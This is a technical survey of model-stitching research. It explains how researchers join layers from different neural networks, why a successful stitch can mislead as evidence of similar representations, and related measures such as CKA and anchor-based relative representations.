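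### How simple the map can be

A less flexible stitch shows more about how two representations are related. Csiszárik and colleagues tried several restrictions. In later layers, direct matching was as accurate with only rotations and reflections as with any linear map. When they limited the rank of the matrix, so that everything had to pass through 4, 8 or 16 numbers, task-loss matching clearly beat direct matching. Direct matching uses its few dimensions for the directions in which the receiver's activations vary most, which are not necessarily the ones its upper layers depend on. They also pushed entries of the matrix towards zero, so that each of the receiver's channels depended on only a few of the sender's. At 80 to 90% zeros, direct matching lost accuracy drastically, while task-loss matching still found a workable stitch.

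In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) restricted the stitch further, to reordering channels and multiplying each by a positive number. These are exactly the symmetries of a ReLU layer, so the stitch would lose no accuracy if two networks differed in nothing else. They tested 32 pairs of small five-layer networks with about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The restricted stitch lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at every ReLU layer but one, and an unrestricted affine stitch barely lowered it. Low-rank stitches did considerably worse than the restricted stitch, despite having more parameters.

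Reordering and scaling therefore account for much of the difference between networks trained from two seeds. The remaining difference may arise because a feature that one network computes in a single channel is spread over several channels in the other. The size of this remaining difference is uncertain because finding the best ordering is a hard search problem, and Godfrey and colleagues could only approximate it.

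### Different training methods, labels and amounts of data

Bansal and colleagues, working at the same time as Csiszárik and colleagues, tested a much wider range of differences between sender and receiver. Their main networks were ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The stitch was a $1\times1$ convolution, which applies the same matrix at every image location, with normalisation before and after it to make training easier. They cut the networks only between residual blocks.

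To compare seeds, Bansal and colleagues used six architectures: ResNet-18 at three widths, the deeper ResNet-164, a plain five-layer network and a vision transformer, which handles patches of an image as a language model handles tokens. Moving the cut up one block at a time gives a series of stitched models that runs from one network to the other. In every series, the penalty stayed within about 3 percentage points at all depths, and the result was similar when the two networks had learned from separate sets of images. They named this property stitching connectivity and conjectured that ordinary training almost always produces it. That would be a real constraint on training, because a large network can fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, many of which could have been internally incompatible.

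Bansal and colleagues then varied the training method. A self-supervised network learns its representation from images without labels, for instance by giving similar activations to two altered versions of the same photograph. Only a linear classifier on top learns from the labels. The team stitched the lower layers of ResNet-50s trained with three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SwAV and DINO) to a ResNet-50 trained on labels, and the penalty was at most about 5 points at any depth. In a similar test with SimCLR and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the penalty was at most 3 points, about the same as between two networks trained with different seeds, and the stitch worked in both directions.

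Poor labels did little harm to the lower layers. Bansal and colleagues stitched senders trained on such labels to a normally trained receiver. One sender had learned only to tell animals from objects, and the others were trained on CIFAR-10 labels of which 10%, 50% or all were random. The senders' upper layers worked less well than the receiver's own, but the first half of their layers worked just as well, except in the network trained only on random labels.

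Bansal and colleagues also tested the "Anna Karenina" prediction that the lower layers of a better network should improve a weaker receiver:

- **More data:** The receiver had learned from 10,000 images. Lower layers from a network trained on 25,000 images reduced its error, and those from a network trained on 5,000 increased it, mostly in the middle of the network.
- **Longer training:** The receiver had gone through the data 80 times. Layers from the same network after 160 passes improved it.
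- **Greater width:** Layers from a wider network improved a narrower one. Layers from a narrower network did not improve a wider one.

These results were not guaranteed, because a network that has seen more images might have learned complex features that a weaker network's upper layers could not use. The result on data suggested that the lowest and highest layers need few examples, so Bansal and colleagues trained about half the layers on 5,000 images, froze them and trained the rest on the full dataset. The resulting network came within 2 to 3 points of one trained normally.

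### Layers that depend on their neighbours

Cutting a network can reduce its accuracy even when both sides of the cut come from that same network. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) showed this without a stitch in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They randomly split ImageNet's classes into two halves of 500 and trained an eight-layer network on each, with an error of 37.5%. For the control, they froze a network's first $n$ layers, reset all layers above to random weights and retrained those on the same 500 classes.

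When Yosinski and colleagues kept the lowest one or two layers fixed and trained new upper layers, the network performed as well as the original. When they kept three to six, it performed worse, most clearly at four and five. With seven, it nearly matched the original. They attributed the drop to fragile co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training in ways that training the upper layers alone could not recover. The drop disappeared when they let all the layers train.

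This control separated two causes of failure when lower layers were moved from a network trained on one half of the classes to a network trained on the other. At layers 3 to 5, most of the drop in accuracy came from broken co-adaptation between layers, which is unrelated to the task. At layers 6 and 7, most of it came from features specific to the original classes. At the highest cut, the total drop was about 8 points when the classes were split at random, and about 25 when one half contained man-made things and the other natural ones.

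A stitching experiment keeps the receiver's upper layers, so they don't need to relearn anything. But those layers are adjusted to the particular lower layers they were trained with, so the stitch has to supply the kind of input those lower layers gave them. Lenc and Vedaldi used the same term, fragile co-adaptation, for the small drops in performance when they stitched a layer to itself. But a perfect stitch exists in that case, so the drop shows only that their training didn't find it.

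### Different architectures and larger models

The penalties were much less regular when the two networks had different designs. In their 2018 experiments, Lenc and Vedaldi combined AlexNet, with an error of 42.5%, with the stronger classifiers VGG16 (28.5%) and ResNet-50 (24.6%):

| Sender | Receiver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | AlexNet | Error as low as 34.9%, better than AlexNet alone |
| AlexNet | VGG16 | Works in part, almost always with a clear loss |
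| ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Poor at most cuts, good near the top |
| VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Error above 90% at every cut |

Spatial resolution predicted success better than depth. Image networks represent a picture on a grid that becomes coarser towards the output, and when the grids of the two joined layers differ in size, the stitch has to resample one to fit the other. Lenc and Vedaldi suspected that feeding VGG16's representations into ResNet-50 failed because VGG16 has no residual connections, but they did not test this.

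They also stitched different layers within a single network. Feeding a later layer's output back into an earlier position, so the signal passed through some layers twice, usually did little harm. Skipping layers could do a lot of harm, because a linear map cannot replace the skipped nonlinear steps. The early and late networks in the wheel-and-wing example show the same asymmetry, although there the output that could be converted back came from the network that was further along.

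An error above 90% doesn't prove that two networks are incompatible, because the training of the stitch may be at fault. Mai and colleagues found a case where it was, using two large vision transformers with 24 layers each. DINOv2 was trained on images alone, and SigLIP2 on images with text. When they stitched DINOv2's first two layers to SigLIP2's remaining layers, task-loss matching reached an accuracy of only 25.1% at classifying satellite images, although simple linear classifiers on the two models' final features reached 46.7% and 53.5%. The training signal had to pass back through 22 frozen layers before it reached the stitch, which started from random weights.

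Mai and colleagues then trained the stitch in two stages, first to make the stitched model reproduce SigLIP2's final features and then to do the task. Accuracy rose to 51.7% with the same frozen layers and the same kind of stitch. Matching the activations at the cut helped less as a first stage (33.1%), because the frozen layers above the cut can amplify small errors. When the cut came after layer 22, with few layers left above it, the two-stage method gave a smaller gain (71.8% against 68.6%).

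### The premise that a stitch only translates

Bansal and colleagues inferred from their low penalties that good networks learn similar representations, and Csiszárik and colleagues inferred from theirs that being easy to match is a robust property of common vision models. Both inferences assume that the stitch only translates one network's representation into the other's. The weights on either side of the stitch are frozen, so if the stitched model does well, the sender's activations must contain what the task requires. But if the stitch can do a substantial part of the task itself, a low penalty might only mean that the sender's activations contain information the stitch can use.

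Bansal and colleagues defended the premise with two checks. First, the control with a randomly initialised sender had a high penalty at later cuts on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the stitch could not produce the features the upper layers needed from arbitrary activations. Second, they let the stitch combine information from grids of up to $9\times9$ neighbouring image locations instead of a single location. This made the stitch far more powerful but hardly changed the error when stitching between two seeds.

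The control is stricter than it may seem, because random layers can be quite useful to a network that is free to adapt, as Bansal and colleagues' retraining test showed. Yosinski and colleagues got a different result with their eight-layer network on ImageNet. Its accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. With three layers, though, training had failed to converge, and they thought better settings might help.

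However, a random network is a weak control. Its upper layers carry little information that a simple map could use, so a stitch that fails on them might still reorganise a trained network's activations, which are rich but arranged differently. Wider layers also give the stitch more adjustable numbers with which to do this. At the top of ResNet-50, with 2,048 channels, the matrix and the fixed vector contain about 4.2 million, and task-loss matching trains all of them to produce the right answers.

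This concern applied particularly to the stitch that Mai and colleagues used, a small two-layer network with a ReLU that could compute new features. As a control, they inserted the same kind of stitch into DINOv2 alone and into SigLIP2 alone, at the same depth and with the same training. The combinations of the two models did better than either control, so the stitch's own capacity cannot explain the whole gain. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) is among the later works that directly dispute the translation premise for affine stitches trained on the task loss.

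## Experiments in which a successful stitch misleads

If a stitch just translates, it should succeed only between layers that do similar work. Several teams have built cases in which a stitch succeeds even though the two sides clearly differ.

### Layers far apart in depth

Bansal and colleagues had stitched only between corresponding layers, but Hernandez and colleagues, in *Model Stitching*, also joined layers at different depths. They trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10, each to above 90% accuracy. For each of the 256 ordered pairs, they stitched every residual block of the sender to every residual block of the receiver.

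A sender layer fitted nearly every place in the receiver at or below its own relative depth, although the researchers had expected it to fit only one place, or perhaps a few neighbouring ones. Activations from three quarters of the way up the sender, for example, gave an accuracy near 90% anywhere in the lower three quarters of the receiver. Stitches from a low sender layer to a high place in the receiver did worse. The pattern also appeared between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and mostly disappeared when one of the networks had random weights.

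The direction of this effect is fairly unsurprising. Lenc and Vedaldi had already found that feeding a later layer back into an earlier position usually did little harm, and activations that have been processed further should be easier to use. The size of the gap between the layers is harder to explain, because the receiver's first blocks normally process something close to the raw image, yet they can use activations from a layer that has almost finished classifying it.

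Hernandez and colleagues considered several explanations. Upper layers might keep more detail about the image than researchers assume, or the receiver might need only class information. Or the stitch might produce unrealistic activations that still lead the receiver to the right answer, which they called the hacking hypothesis. If so, the stitch's output should be much farther from the receiver's own activations than the output of a directly matched stitch is. It was usually farther, but not by the many orders of magnitude they had hoped for, so they drew no conclusion.

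### A layer that does not match itself

Balogh and Jelasity, in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found better evidence for the hacking hypothesis. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, and compared the two ways of fitting an affine stitch. In the notation used so far, with $y$ for the correct label and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images, these are

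$$\text{task-loss matching:}\quad \min_T\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(B_{>j}(T(A_{\le i}(x))),\,y\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{direct matching:}\quad \min_T\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert T(A_{\le i}(x)) - B_{\le j}(x)\big\rVert\Big]$$

Balogh and Jelasity computed the directly matched stitch from 100 images, then trained it with the task loss for 30 passes. Their similarity score was the stitched model's accuracy divided by the receiver's.

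Any sensible measure of similarity should rate a layer as most similar to itself. One experiment tested this by stitching each network's layers to one another and checking whether each layer scored highest when stitched to itself. It also tested whether layers scored highest with the corresponding layer in another network of the same design. Random guessing would pick the right layer 1 time in 8 for ResNet-18, which has 8 blocks, and 1 time in 12 for ViT-Ti, which has 12.

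| Layer to identify | Task-loss matching | Direct matching | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, ResNet-18 | 63.75% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Itself, ViT-Ti | 24.17% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Counterpart in another ResNet-18 | 35.28% | 66.39% | 12.5% |
| Counterpart in another ViT-Ti | 10.00% | 11.85% | 8.3% |

When a layer is stitched to itself, direct matching finds the identity map, which reproduces the receiver exactly. Task-loss training started from that map but moved away from it. Most of the task-loss scores were high, so the top-ranked layer often depends on small differences, and the percentages do not mean that the wrong layers scored much higher. But a measure that scores a distant layer about the same as the layer itself is not a useful measure of similarity. Direct matching did much better within a network, but between two transformers it was barely better than guessing.

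Balogh and Jelasity then tested whether the stitches produced activations that the receiver never normally sees. For each receiver layer, they trained a separate network, the detector, to classify images from that layer's normal activations. If its scores for the classes are $z_1,\dots,z_K$, the detector assigns each input an energy:

$$\text{energy} = -\log\sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

They trained the detector further to give low energy to normal activations and high energy to activations from unrelated images. To test a stitch, they measured how well the energy separates the stitch's output from the receiver's normal activations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

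For task-loss stitches, the result was close to 1 in most cases, even though the stitched models were mostly accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. Some stitches between a layer and itself also came to produce abnormal activations, even though they started as the identity map. By contrast, the activations from directly matched stitches looked abnormal only when accuracy was low.

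Csiszárik and colleagues had already observed stitches trained on task loss moving away from the receiver's activations. The detector shows that these stitches often produce activations outside the receiver's normal range. This undermines the idea that the stitch translates activations into the receiver's usual input, but it doesn't establish how different the information on the two sides of the stitch can be.

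### Colours, noise and birdsong

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, addressed that question by training networks to use known kinds of information. They coloured the backgrounds of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the version they called Correlated, each digit has its own background colour (every 0 is on red, every 1 on green, and so on), so either shape or colour is enough to identify the digit. They trained one ResNet-18, the Digit network, on images with random background colours, so that only the digit's shape was useful. They trained another, the Colour network, to identify the background colour while the digits varied at random.

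They then joined the Colour network's lower layers to the Digit network's upper layers and trained the stitch on the Correlated images. The Digit network alone classified 97.8% of these images correctly. The stitched model reached 99.9% when the cut came before the first residual block, and it beat the Digit network at every other cut too. The usual criterion would therefore count the two networks as fully compatible, even though one identifies colours and the other identifies shapes.

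The same experiments cast doubt on the idea that a negative penalty means the sender has the better representation. A third network, Colour-Only, was trained only on patches of plain colour. As the sender, it raised the Digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%. With the roles swapped, the Digit network raised Colour-Only's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%. By that reasoning, each representation would have to be better than the other. Even stitching the Digit network to itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%. The stitch had presumably picked up some of the colour information that the Digit network had learned to ignore.

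The Colour network may have passed on the shape of the digits without using it, so Smith and colleagues trained and tested the stitch on plain patches of colour, each colour standing for one digit. The receiver had been trained on ordinary greyscale digits and had an accuracy of 99.0%. The stitched model classified 100% of the patches correctly at every cut.

Next, they replaced the sender with artificial samples, scattered closely around a random point for each class in the receiver's activation space. They stitched this clustered noise into the Digit network with full success, then repeated the test with 1,000 clusters and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They also paired ten ImageNet classes with ten bird species, and fed photographs from those classes through an ImageNet network and into a network trained to recognise the species from spectrograms of their songs. Two further tests used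 Stylized ImageNet, a collection in which local texture no longer predicts the class, so a network has to rely more on shape.

| Cut before | Noise to ImageNet | ImageNet to birdsong | ImageNet to Stylized | Stylized to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 4.8% | 15.4% | 58.4% | 10.6% |
| Block 2 | 4.1% | 19.0% | 58.6% | 11.2% |
| Block 3 | 96.6% | 25.0% | 61.5% | 17.6% |
| Block 4 | 100% | 46.2% | 65.3% | 30.3% |
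| Block 5 | 100% | 75.6% | 70.4% | 45.5% |
| Output layer | 100% | 88.4% | 74.3% | 49.2% |
| Receiver alone | 76.1% | 78.0% | 60.2% | 76.1% |

The birdsong result is weaker than it sounds because the stitched model beat the receiver only at the last cut. Insulla and colleagues showed that a stitch there amounts to training a new output layer for the sender, so its success reveals nothing about the birdsong network. The noise result is much stronger because at the third and fourth blocks the signal still had to pass through frozen residual blocks of the ImageNet network.

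In a last variation, Smith and colleagues cut a greyscale digit network and stitched it back to itself, but trained the stitch on shifted labels, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. In the later layers, the stitched network performed as well as the original. The network must represent 7s and 8s differently to distinguish them, yet the stitch could convert the sender's representation of a 7 into one that the receiver classified as an 8.

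### Why clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues suggest that the stitches worked largely because the sender's activations formed well-separated clusters, regardless of what information the clusters were based on. A short derivation shows why well-separated clusters can be sufficient.

Suppose there are $K$ classes, and the sender's activations for class $k$ all lie close to a centre $\mu_k$. Choose any $K$ target points $t_1,\dots,t_K$ in the receiver's activation space, for instance the activations of one image from each class that the receiver classifies with confidence. We want an affine map with $M\mu_k + c = t_k$ for every $k$. Collect the differences between the centres, and between the targets, as the columns of two matrices:

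$$D = \big[\mu_2-\mu_1,\ \dots,\ \mu_K-\mu_1\big],\qquad E = \big[t_2-t_1,\ \dots,\ t_K-t_1\big]$$

The centres are affinely independent if the columns of $D$ are linearly independent, in other words if no centre lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the others. In that case $D^\top D$ is invertible, and we can set

$$M = E\,(D^\top D)^{-1}D^\top,\qquad c = t_1 - M\mu_1$$

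Multiplying out gives $MD = E$, so $M(\mu_k-\mu_1) = t_k - t_1$ and therefore $M\mu_k + c = t_k$. The argument holds whatever the clusters and targets represent.

For example, take three clusters centred at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and targets $(5,5)$, $(5,9)$ and $(2,5)$. The map is

$$T(a) = \begin{pmatrix}0&-3\\4&0\end{pmatrix}a + \begin{pmatrix}5\\5\end{pmatrix}$$

A sample at $(0.9, 0.1)$, near the second centre, lands at $(4.7, 8.6)$, close to its target $(5,9)$. We can shift the labels just by assigning the targets in a different order and solving again.

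In general, a sample at $\mu_k + e$ lands at $t_k + Me$. The receiver still classifies it correctly if $Me$ is too small to move it across a decision boundary, so the clusters have to be tight compared with the distances between them. To test this, Smith and colleagues increased the radius of the noise clusters from 0.5 to 1.0 at one cut into a digit network with an accuracy of 98%. The stitched accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. The choice of radius can therefore make the stitching penalty for pure noise negative, zero or positive.

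Affine independence is easy to achieve with few classes and many dimensions. Ten points drawn at random in a space of nine or more dimensions are practically certain to be affinely independent. A trained classifier's upper layers also tend to group images by class, which would explain much of what Hernandez and colleagues found. A late sender layer has already formed these clusters, so a stitch can move them to where an earlier part of the receiver can use them. An early sender layer has not yet formed the clusters, and an affine map can't form them.

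The derivation assumes a stitch that can mix all the activations freely. The usual stitch in an image network is more limited because it applies the same small matrix at every location. Near the input there are few channels and many locations, which may be why the noise failed at the first two blocks of the ImageNet network. Smith and colleagues think longer training might also have helped.

The number of classes also matters, because a space of $p$ dimensions can hold at most $p+1$ affinely independent points. A language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary and a 768-dimensional residual stream has far more possible outputs than that, so no stitch could send one cluster per token to arbitrary places. Low penalties between language models are therefore harder to explain in this way than low penalties between ten-class image classifiers.

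### What the stitching penalty measures

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, reach a compatible conclusion using information theory. They start from usable information, which is how much a representation reduces the loss of a predictor chosen from a fixed, limited family. If that family consists of the receiver's upper layers, with or without an allowed stitch in front, the stitching penalty is exactly the usable information about the label that the receiver's representation adds to the sender's. The penalty here is measured in cross-entropy, with negative values set to zero.

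This explains the result with the coloured digits. On the Correlated images, the colour determines the label completely, so the Colour network's activations already contain all the information about the label that the Digit network's could add. The penalty doesn't measure what the activations contain about the rest of the image. It also covers only one direction, and Almudévar and Ortega recommend stitching both ways before calling two representations similar. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers, the two directions often gave very different results. Testing both directions would not have revealed the difference between the Colour and Digit networks, though, because on the Correlated images the Digit network's lower layers also worked perfectly with the Colour network's upper layers when the cut came before the first block.

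A successful stitch is weaker evidence when the task has few classes than when it has many. CIFAR-100 has 100 image classes grouped into 20 broader ones, and Almudévar and Ortega trained stitches for both sets of labels on the same frozen networks. Apart from rare exceptions at the top of the range, pairs of layers scored at least as high on the 20 broad classes as on the 100 narrow ones. They also compared the stitches' accuracy with how well an affine map could reconstruct one representation from the other. When reconstruction was good, the stitch nearly always succeeded, but many stitches also succeeded when reconstruction was poor.

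### Objections to the misleading cases

The most obvious objection to the tests with noise, birdsong, plain colours and shifted labels is that they train the stitch on a task the receiver never learned. Bansal and colleagues used one task throughout and never proposed training a stitch to turn noise into ImageNet classes. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this departure, which they made to rule out leaked information. The test with the Correlated images does not have this problem, because both networks already solve that task almost perfectly.

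That test keeps the task the same, but it can't rule out a leak of shape information, since the digits are present in every image. The other group of experiments rules out a leak but changes the task. Neither group is decisive alone, but together they make a strong case against treating a low penalty as evidence of shared information.

The coloured images are also so easy to classify that training the sender hardly matters. When Smith and colleagues used a sender with random weights, the stitched model still classified 100% of the plain patches correctly at every cut. On the Correlated images, random senders also beat the Digit network, though by less than trained ones did. A linear classifier could sort the patches perfectly using activations from any depth of an untrained ResNet-18. Bansal and colleagues' control with a random sender would therefore have shown that these results were uninformative.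 Smith and colleagues see the success of random senders as further support for their view, since untrained layers also leave the colours in separate clusters. Both points are fair, but the control deserves more weight than they give it, because it takes little compute and would have caught this failure.

Another possible remedy is direct matching, which fits the stitch to the receiver's own activations on the same image. It can't produce shifted labels, and it can't be applied to clustered noise, which has no corresponding image. But it can still mislead when both networks group the same images by class. The best affine fit then maps each of the sender's clusters to the average of the receiver's activations for that class. If the receiver's clusters are tight, as they often are in its upper layers, the fit is close even if one network sorted the images by colour and the other by shape.

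### Matching later layers and testing invariances

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, tested whether a different way of fitting the stitch could solve the problem. Their first proposal, functional latent alignment, asks the stitched model to reproduce the receiver's activations at the cut and at every layer above it except the output. Let $b_\ell(x)$ be the receiver's activations after layer $\ell$ and $\hat b_\ell(x)$ those of the stitched model. For a receiver with $L$ layers, the stitch minimises

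$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\ell=j}^{L-1} w_\ell\,\frac{\lVert \hat b_\ell(x)-b_\ell(x)\rVert}{\lVert b_\ell(x)\rVert}\right]$$

where the weights $w_\ell$ add up to 1 and are equal by default. This is a compromise between direct matching and task-loss matching.

One experiment used ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with the same normally trained network as the receiver throughout. One of the senders had learned from images with a few added pixels whose colour gave away the class, and it performed only slightly better than chance on images without them. The stitches were trained on images with the added pixels and were scored by how closely the stitched model's output probabilities agreed with the receiver's. In the upper layers, agreement was high whether the stitch was fitted by training on labels, training on the receiver's output probabilities, direct matching or functional latent alignment, so even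 matching the later layers did not reveal that the sender relied on the added pixels.

Their second proposal changes the images instead. For each training image $x$, they start from random noise and adjust it over 200 steps until the sender can hardly distinguish the result, $x'$, from the original:

$$\frac{\lVert A_{\le i}(x')-A_{\le i}(x)\rVert}{\lVert A_{\le i}(x)\rVert}\ \le\ \rho$$

for a small $\rho$. To a person, $x'$ may look nothing like $x$. The stitch then learns from these artificial images, with the receiver's own response to $x'$ as the target, and the test uses ordinary images. If both networks rely on the same features, $x'$ has the features that the receiver needs, its response is the right one, and the stitch learns a useful map. If the sender relies only on the added pixels, $x'$ contains those pixels and little else, and the receiver's response to it is useless as a target.

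With this invariance-aware stitching, agreement for the sender trained on added pixels soon fell to chance as the cut moved up the network. The drop was smaller for a self-supervised sender, smaller still for a sender that differed from the receiver only in its seed, and smallest when the receiver was its own sender. When Athanasiadis and colleagues trained the stitch on the same artificial images with the correct labels as the target, agreement stayed high, so the images had kept what the sender needed. The fall to chance is also evidence against a leak, because if the sender's activations had determined the ordinary features of each image, the artificial images would have contained those features and the receiver would have recognised them.

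They ran a further test with a sender trained on ImageNet classes and a receiver trained on CIFAR-10. Neither network had seen the telltale pixels, but the images used to train and test the stitch contained them. They measured how much the stitched model relied on the pixels by swapping them between classes in the test images and checking how far agreement fell. Stitches fitted by every standard method still relied on the pixels. Invariance-aware stitching greatly reduced this reliance, often to almost nothing.

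In 2023, Balogh and Jelasity reported that ordinary networks are functionally similar to robust ones, meaning networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. Using the stricter test, Athanasiadis and colleagues found clear differences between the two kinds, and the highest agreement between pairs of robust networks. But ordinary networks are known to respond to artificial images in idiosyncratic ways, so some of the lost agreement may have little to do with how the networks handle real photographs. On one larger transformer, the version of the test that matches output probabilities failed to recover the identity map even when sender and receiver were the same network. No method of fitting was best for every architecture, and Athanasiadis and colleagues note that there is no independent standard of similarity against which to judge the methods.

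### The dispute over failed stitches

Balogh and Jelasity distrust a successful task-loss stitch but hold that a failed one is still good evidence of a difference. This is presumably because task-loss training allows any activations that lower the loss, including ones that never normally occur in the receiver, so if the stitch still fails, the sender probably lacks something the receiver needs.

Smith and colleagues disagree, arguing that a failure may only mean that training did not find a good map. They trained their larger stitches for just 20 passes, without tuning the settings. For one VGG19 receiver with noise stitched in near the input, accuracy varied between 40% and 80% depending on the stitch's starting weights.

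A stitch can also fail because the images are hard to classify. Stitching the Stylized network into the ImageNet network never gave more than 49.2% accuracy on the stylized images, far below the ImageNet network's 76.1% on ordinary photographs. But the Stylized network itself classified only 56.2% of these images correctly, so the stitched model had little chance of reaching 76.1%, however well the two networks matched.

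Experiments by Mai and colleagues support this more cautious reading. Their two-stage training more than doubled the accuracy of the stitch after layer 2, but that stitch included a nonlinear step. With a purely linear stitch after the same layer, the same training reached only 26.1% accuracy, but 50.3% when the two networks swapped roles. Anyone who tried only the linear stitch in the first direction would have concluded that these models' early layers are incompatible.

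If the stitch could be any function and training always found the best one, failure would prove that the sender's activations lack information about the label, because no map can add missing information. Almudévar and Ortega show that with an affine stitch, failure even after perfect training means only that the information is not in a form that an affine map and this receiver can use.

Two checks can narrow down the cause. The first is to train a simple classifier directly on the sender's activations at the cut. If it does well, the information is present, and the problem lies in the map or its training. The second is to stitch the receiver to itself at the same depth, with the same training and random starting weights. A perfect stitch exists here, so if training fails to find it, a failure with another sender means little. Balogh and Jelasity used small networks and started every stitch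 from the directly matched solution, so training was less likely to miss a good stitch. Their position is therefore more convincing for their own experiments than for a 24-layer model with a randomly initialised stitch near the input.

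## Comparing representations without training a stitch

A stitch trained on labels can create agreement between two networks, as the stitches from noise and birdsong did. Other methods compare the networks' activations directly, or fit a map between them, without using labels. Agreement found this way can still be due to chance, but it can't have been created by training a stitch on the task.

### Centred kernel alignment

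The best-known measure of this kind is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is the kernel alignment that Insulla and colleagues used, with one extra step: we first subtract from each activation its average over the inputs. With $K_A$ and $K_B$ for the two networks' tables of inner products, the formula is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_A(i,j)\,K_B(i,j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_A(i,j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_B(i,j)^2}}$$

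It ranges from 0 to 1, and the networks can have different widths because both tables have one row per input. For example, suppose $A$'s activations for four inputs are $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and $B$'s are the same except that the first activation is three times as large. The averages are already zero, and the tables are

$$K_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_B=\begin{pmatrix}9&-9&0&0\\-9&9&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

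The products of matching entries add up to 40, so CKA is $40/(\sqrt{8}\sqrt{328}) \approx 0.78$.

CKA ignores shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale, but not unequal stretching. An affine stitch could fully undo the stretch in this example. The two methods disagree even more when we add useless dimensions. If we append a third number to $A$'s activations, 3 for the first two inputs and −3 for the others, CKA between the original and longer lists is only 0.08. A stitch from the longer list would have no penalty, as with Bansal and colleagues' 1,000 random numbers.

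CKA can also be high when stitching fails. Suppose the receiver is $B$ and the sender is a network that has the same first activation as $B$ but always outputs 0 for the second. CKA is 0.99 because the first activation accounts for most of the variation. But the sender gives the third and fourth inputs identical activations, so every stitch will fail if the task is to tell those two inputs apart.

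### Joining networks through anchors

Relative representations make it possible to join two networks without training a stitch. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, presents the method, which he and Valentino Maiorca developed with colleagues. It describes each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. With $E(z)$ for a network's activations on input $z$ and $a_1,\dots,a_k$ for the anchors, the relative representation is

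$$r(z) = \big[\cos(E(z),E(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \cos(E(z),E(a_k))\big]$$

The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose the anchors and run them through the lower layers of both networks.
2. Train the receiver's upper layers on the relative representations that its own lower layers produce.
3. Replace the receiver's lower layers with the sender's, and compute the sender's similarities to the same anchors.

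The method involves no training after the swap. It relies on the fact that rotation and overall scaling preserve angles, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) explains. Suppose one network places two anchors at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and an input at $(3,4)$. The cosines between the input and the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. If a second network rotates everything by a quarter turn and doubles it, the anchors are at $(0,2)$ and $(-2,0)$ and the input is at $(-8,6)$, but the cosines are the same.

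Moschella reports successful transfers in classification, retrieval and generation, with images, text, audio and graphs. In one case, lower layers trained on English text worked with upper layers trained on French. This is better evidence of shared structure than success with a task-trained stitch, because the upper layers had never been adjusted to the sender. However, the receiver must be trained on relative representations in advance, so the method doesn't show that an ordinary pretrained receiver would work with the sender's activations.

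The anchors must match in meaning across the two networks. They can be the same images, or sentences paired with their translations. They must also be numerous and varied enough, as Dar (2025) points out in *mini-vec2vec*. If $(1,0)$ is the only anchor, inputs with activations $(3,4)$ and $(3,-4)$ can't be told apart, because both have a cosine of 0.6 with it. The anchors must span the whole activation space to fully determine an activation's direction, and even then its length is lost. Better anchors also can't correct for one network stretching some coordinates more than others. If the second network triples the first coordinate, $(3,4)$ becomes $(9,4)$, and its cosine with the anchor rises from 0.6 to 0.91.

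### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, which could explain why independently trained networks agree on angles. It suggests three causes of this convergence: fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

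They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Consider a model that learns which observations tend to occur close together in time, and suppose that training makes its inner products match

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + \text{constant}$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for images as for sentences. A vision model and a language model would then have the same table of inner products, apart from a constant. Real images and captions do not correspond one to one, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only if they do.

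*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compares models by the overlap of their nearest neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, it takes the ten closest images according to a vision model and the ten closest captions according to a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. Better language models scored higher with vision models, and more detailed captions also raised the score. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled each other more.

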